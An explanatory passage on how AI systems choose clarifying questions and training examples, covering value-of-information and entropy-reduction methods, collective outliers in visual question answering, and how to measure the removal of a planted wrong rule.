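A chatbot can also ask its user directly. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) traces this work to systems such as GATE, which works out what a user wants through free-form conversation, and STaR-GATE, which trains models to ask better questions. More recent methods score possible questions before asking one.

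*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* uses its weighted list of interpretations to compare asking a question with answering immediately. The language model writes several possible questions and one answer to the original request, then estimates how good that answer would be under each interpretation. The value of answering immediately is the weighted average of these estimates.

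For example, someone asks a chatbot for the best way to get to Paris. The chatbot gives a weight of 0.7 to "fastest" and 0.3 to "cheapest". It could recommend a flight, which would score 0.9 under the first interpretation and 0.2 under the second, so the expected score of answering now is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the chatbot asked which the user meant and could then score 0.9 either way, asking would add 0.21 to the expected score, minus a penalty for interrupting.

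*CLAIM* (2026) looks for the clarifying question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. Several language models answer the request, and the method groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy. It then adds a question and a simulated reply from the user, collects new answers from the same models, and calculates the entropy again. If half the models first recommend a flight and half a coach, the entropy is 1 bit. If they all recommend the coach after the simulated reply, the entropy falls to zero, so the question has reduced it by 1 bit. The question with the largest reduction becomes training data for a model that learns when to ask and what to ask.

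One simulated reply may give a poor estimate, whereas expected information gain averages over all the replies the user might give. The method also misses mistakes that all the models share.

Lower entropy means the models agree more, but a person may still want something else. Designers can test this by giving a simulated user a preference that contradicts the obvious interpretation of the request, then counting how many questions the chatbot asks before it ranks that preference first.

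### Questions that a model can't learn from

Sometimes a method keeps choosing questions because the model never learns from the answers. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found this in models that answer questions about pictures. It tested eight ways of choosing examples on five models and four data sets, and they failed to beat random choice. Similar methods had cut the number of labels needed about tenfold in simpler tasks, such as sorting texts by topic.

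The cause was groups of examples that Karamcheti and colleagues call **collective outliers**, such as questions that asked about writing in the picture or needed outside knowledge. The models couldn't learn to answer these, so they stayed uncertain and the selection methods kept selecting more of them. When the researchers removed such examples from the pool, the methods became significantly more efficient.

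Designers can look for this problem while the questions are still arriving:

1. Group the chosen questions by type, for example those about writing on signs.
2. After each round of training, test the model on new questions of the same type.
3. If it still does badly, ask two people the same questions independently.

If the two people often disagree, the questions are ambiguous. If they agree and the model still doesn't improve, it probably can't learn that type of question in its present form.

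The scores can also help show when a model isn't learning as expected. Suppose 20 successive questions about signs had a total expected information gain of 10 bits, but the members of an ensemble still disagree about new signs as much as before. More labels of the same type would probably be wasted, and the designers should try a model that can read.

In the meantime, they can stop choosing these questions for training, but the system should still ask a human before acting on its own answers, such as when it can't read signs and has to follow one.

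### What to measure

Designers who want to know whether a method can remove a wrong rule can plant one in the training data and record:

- how many judgements it takes to eliminate the wrong rule, for example by bringing its weight below 1/1000;
- how many wrong decisions the system makes before then;
- the same two figures when the human answers randomly chosen questions.

Experiments should record the number of wrong decisions separately from the time taken to find a wrong rule, because two rules can cause the same number of mistakes but take very different times to find by random checking. If a human checks one random decision in every 1,000, about 1,000 contested decisions go wrong before a check finds one, however rare they are, but this takes longer when they are rarer.

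| Share of decisions that the wrong rule changes | Average judgements before random checking finds one | Wrong decisions by then | Loss of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | About 1,000 | 5 points |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | About 1,000 | 0.01 points |

Average accuracy would hardly show the second rule at all, although it causes as many wrong decisions as the first.

One run with random questions isn't enough to estimate the average waiting time, because the standard deviation is about as large as the average. A hundred runs give the average to within about 10%. These runs take no extra human time, because the designers of a planted test already know the right answers.

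Comparing a method with random choice also doesn't show why the method worked. Disputed questions may be useful simply because they are difficult. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to check this when several AI judges score a chatbot's responses. One group contains the training requests on which the judges disagree most, and a second is a random group of the same size. A third has the same range of average scores as the first but is chosen without regard to disagreement. If the first group helps more than the third, disagreement itself was probably useful. The paper's pilot results include only the comparison with the random group.

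Few of the experiments recorded more than part of this:

| Experiment | Judgements to eliminate a wrong rule | Wrong decisions before that | Comparison with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, digits and vehicles | Yes, one label | No | Yes |
| Tamkin and colleagues | No, labels to reach a given accuracy | No | Yes |
| Trinh and colleagues | No, the agent doesn't learn from help | Only missed coins at each rate of asking | Yes |
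| Karamcheti and colleagues | No, average accuracy | No | Yes |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | No, answers to reach a given win rate | No | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | No, answers to reach a given win rate | No | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | No, win rate and standard tests | No | Yes |

Tamkin and colleagues came close by reporting separate figures for mismatched pictures, where a network that still relied on the background would do badly. Outside the table, Cohen and colleagues counted the imitator's questions and the clients it lost, but didn't run one that asked at random. The ReQueST experiments measured how often the finished agent failed. They didn't count wrong decisions during learning, because the agent acted only after the user had judged the hypothetical behaviour.
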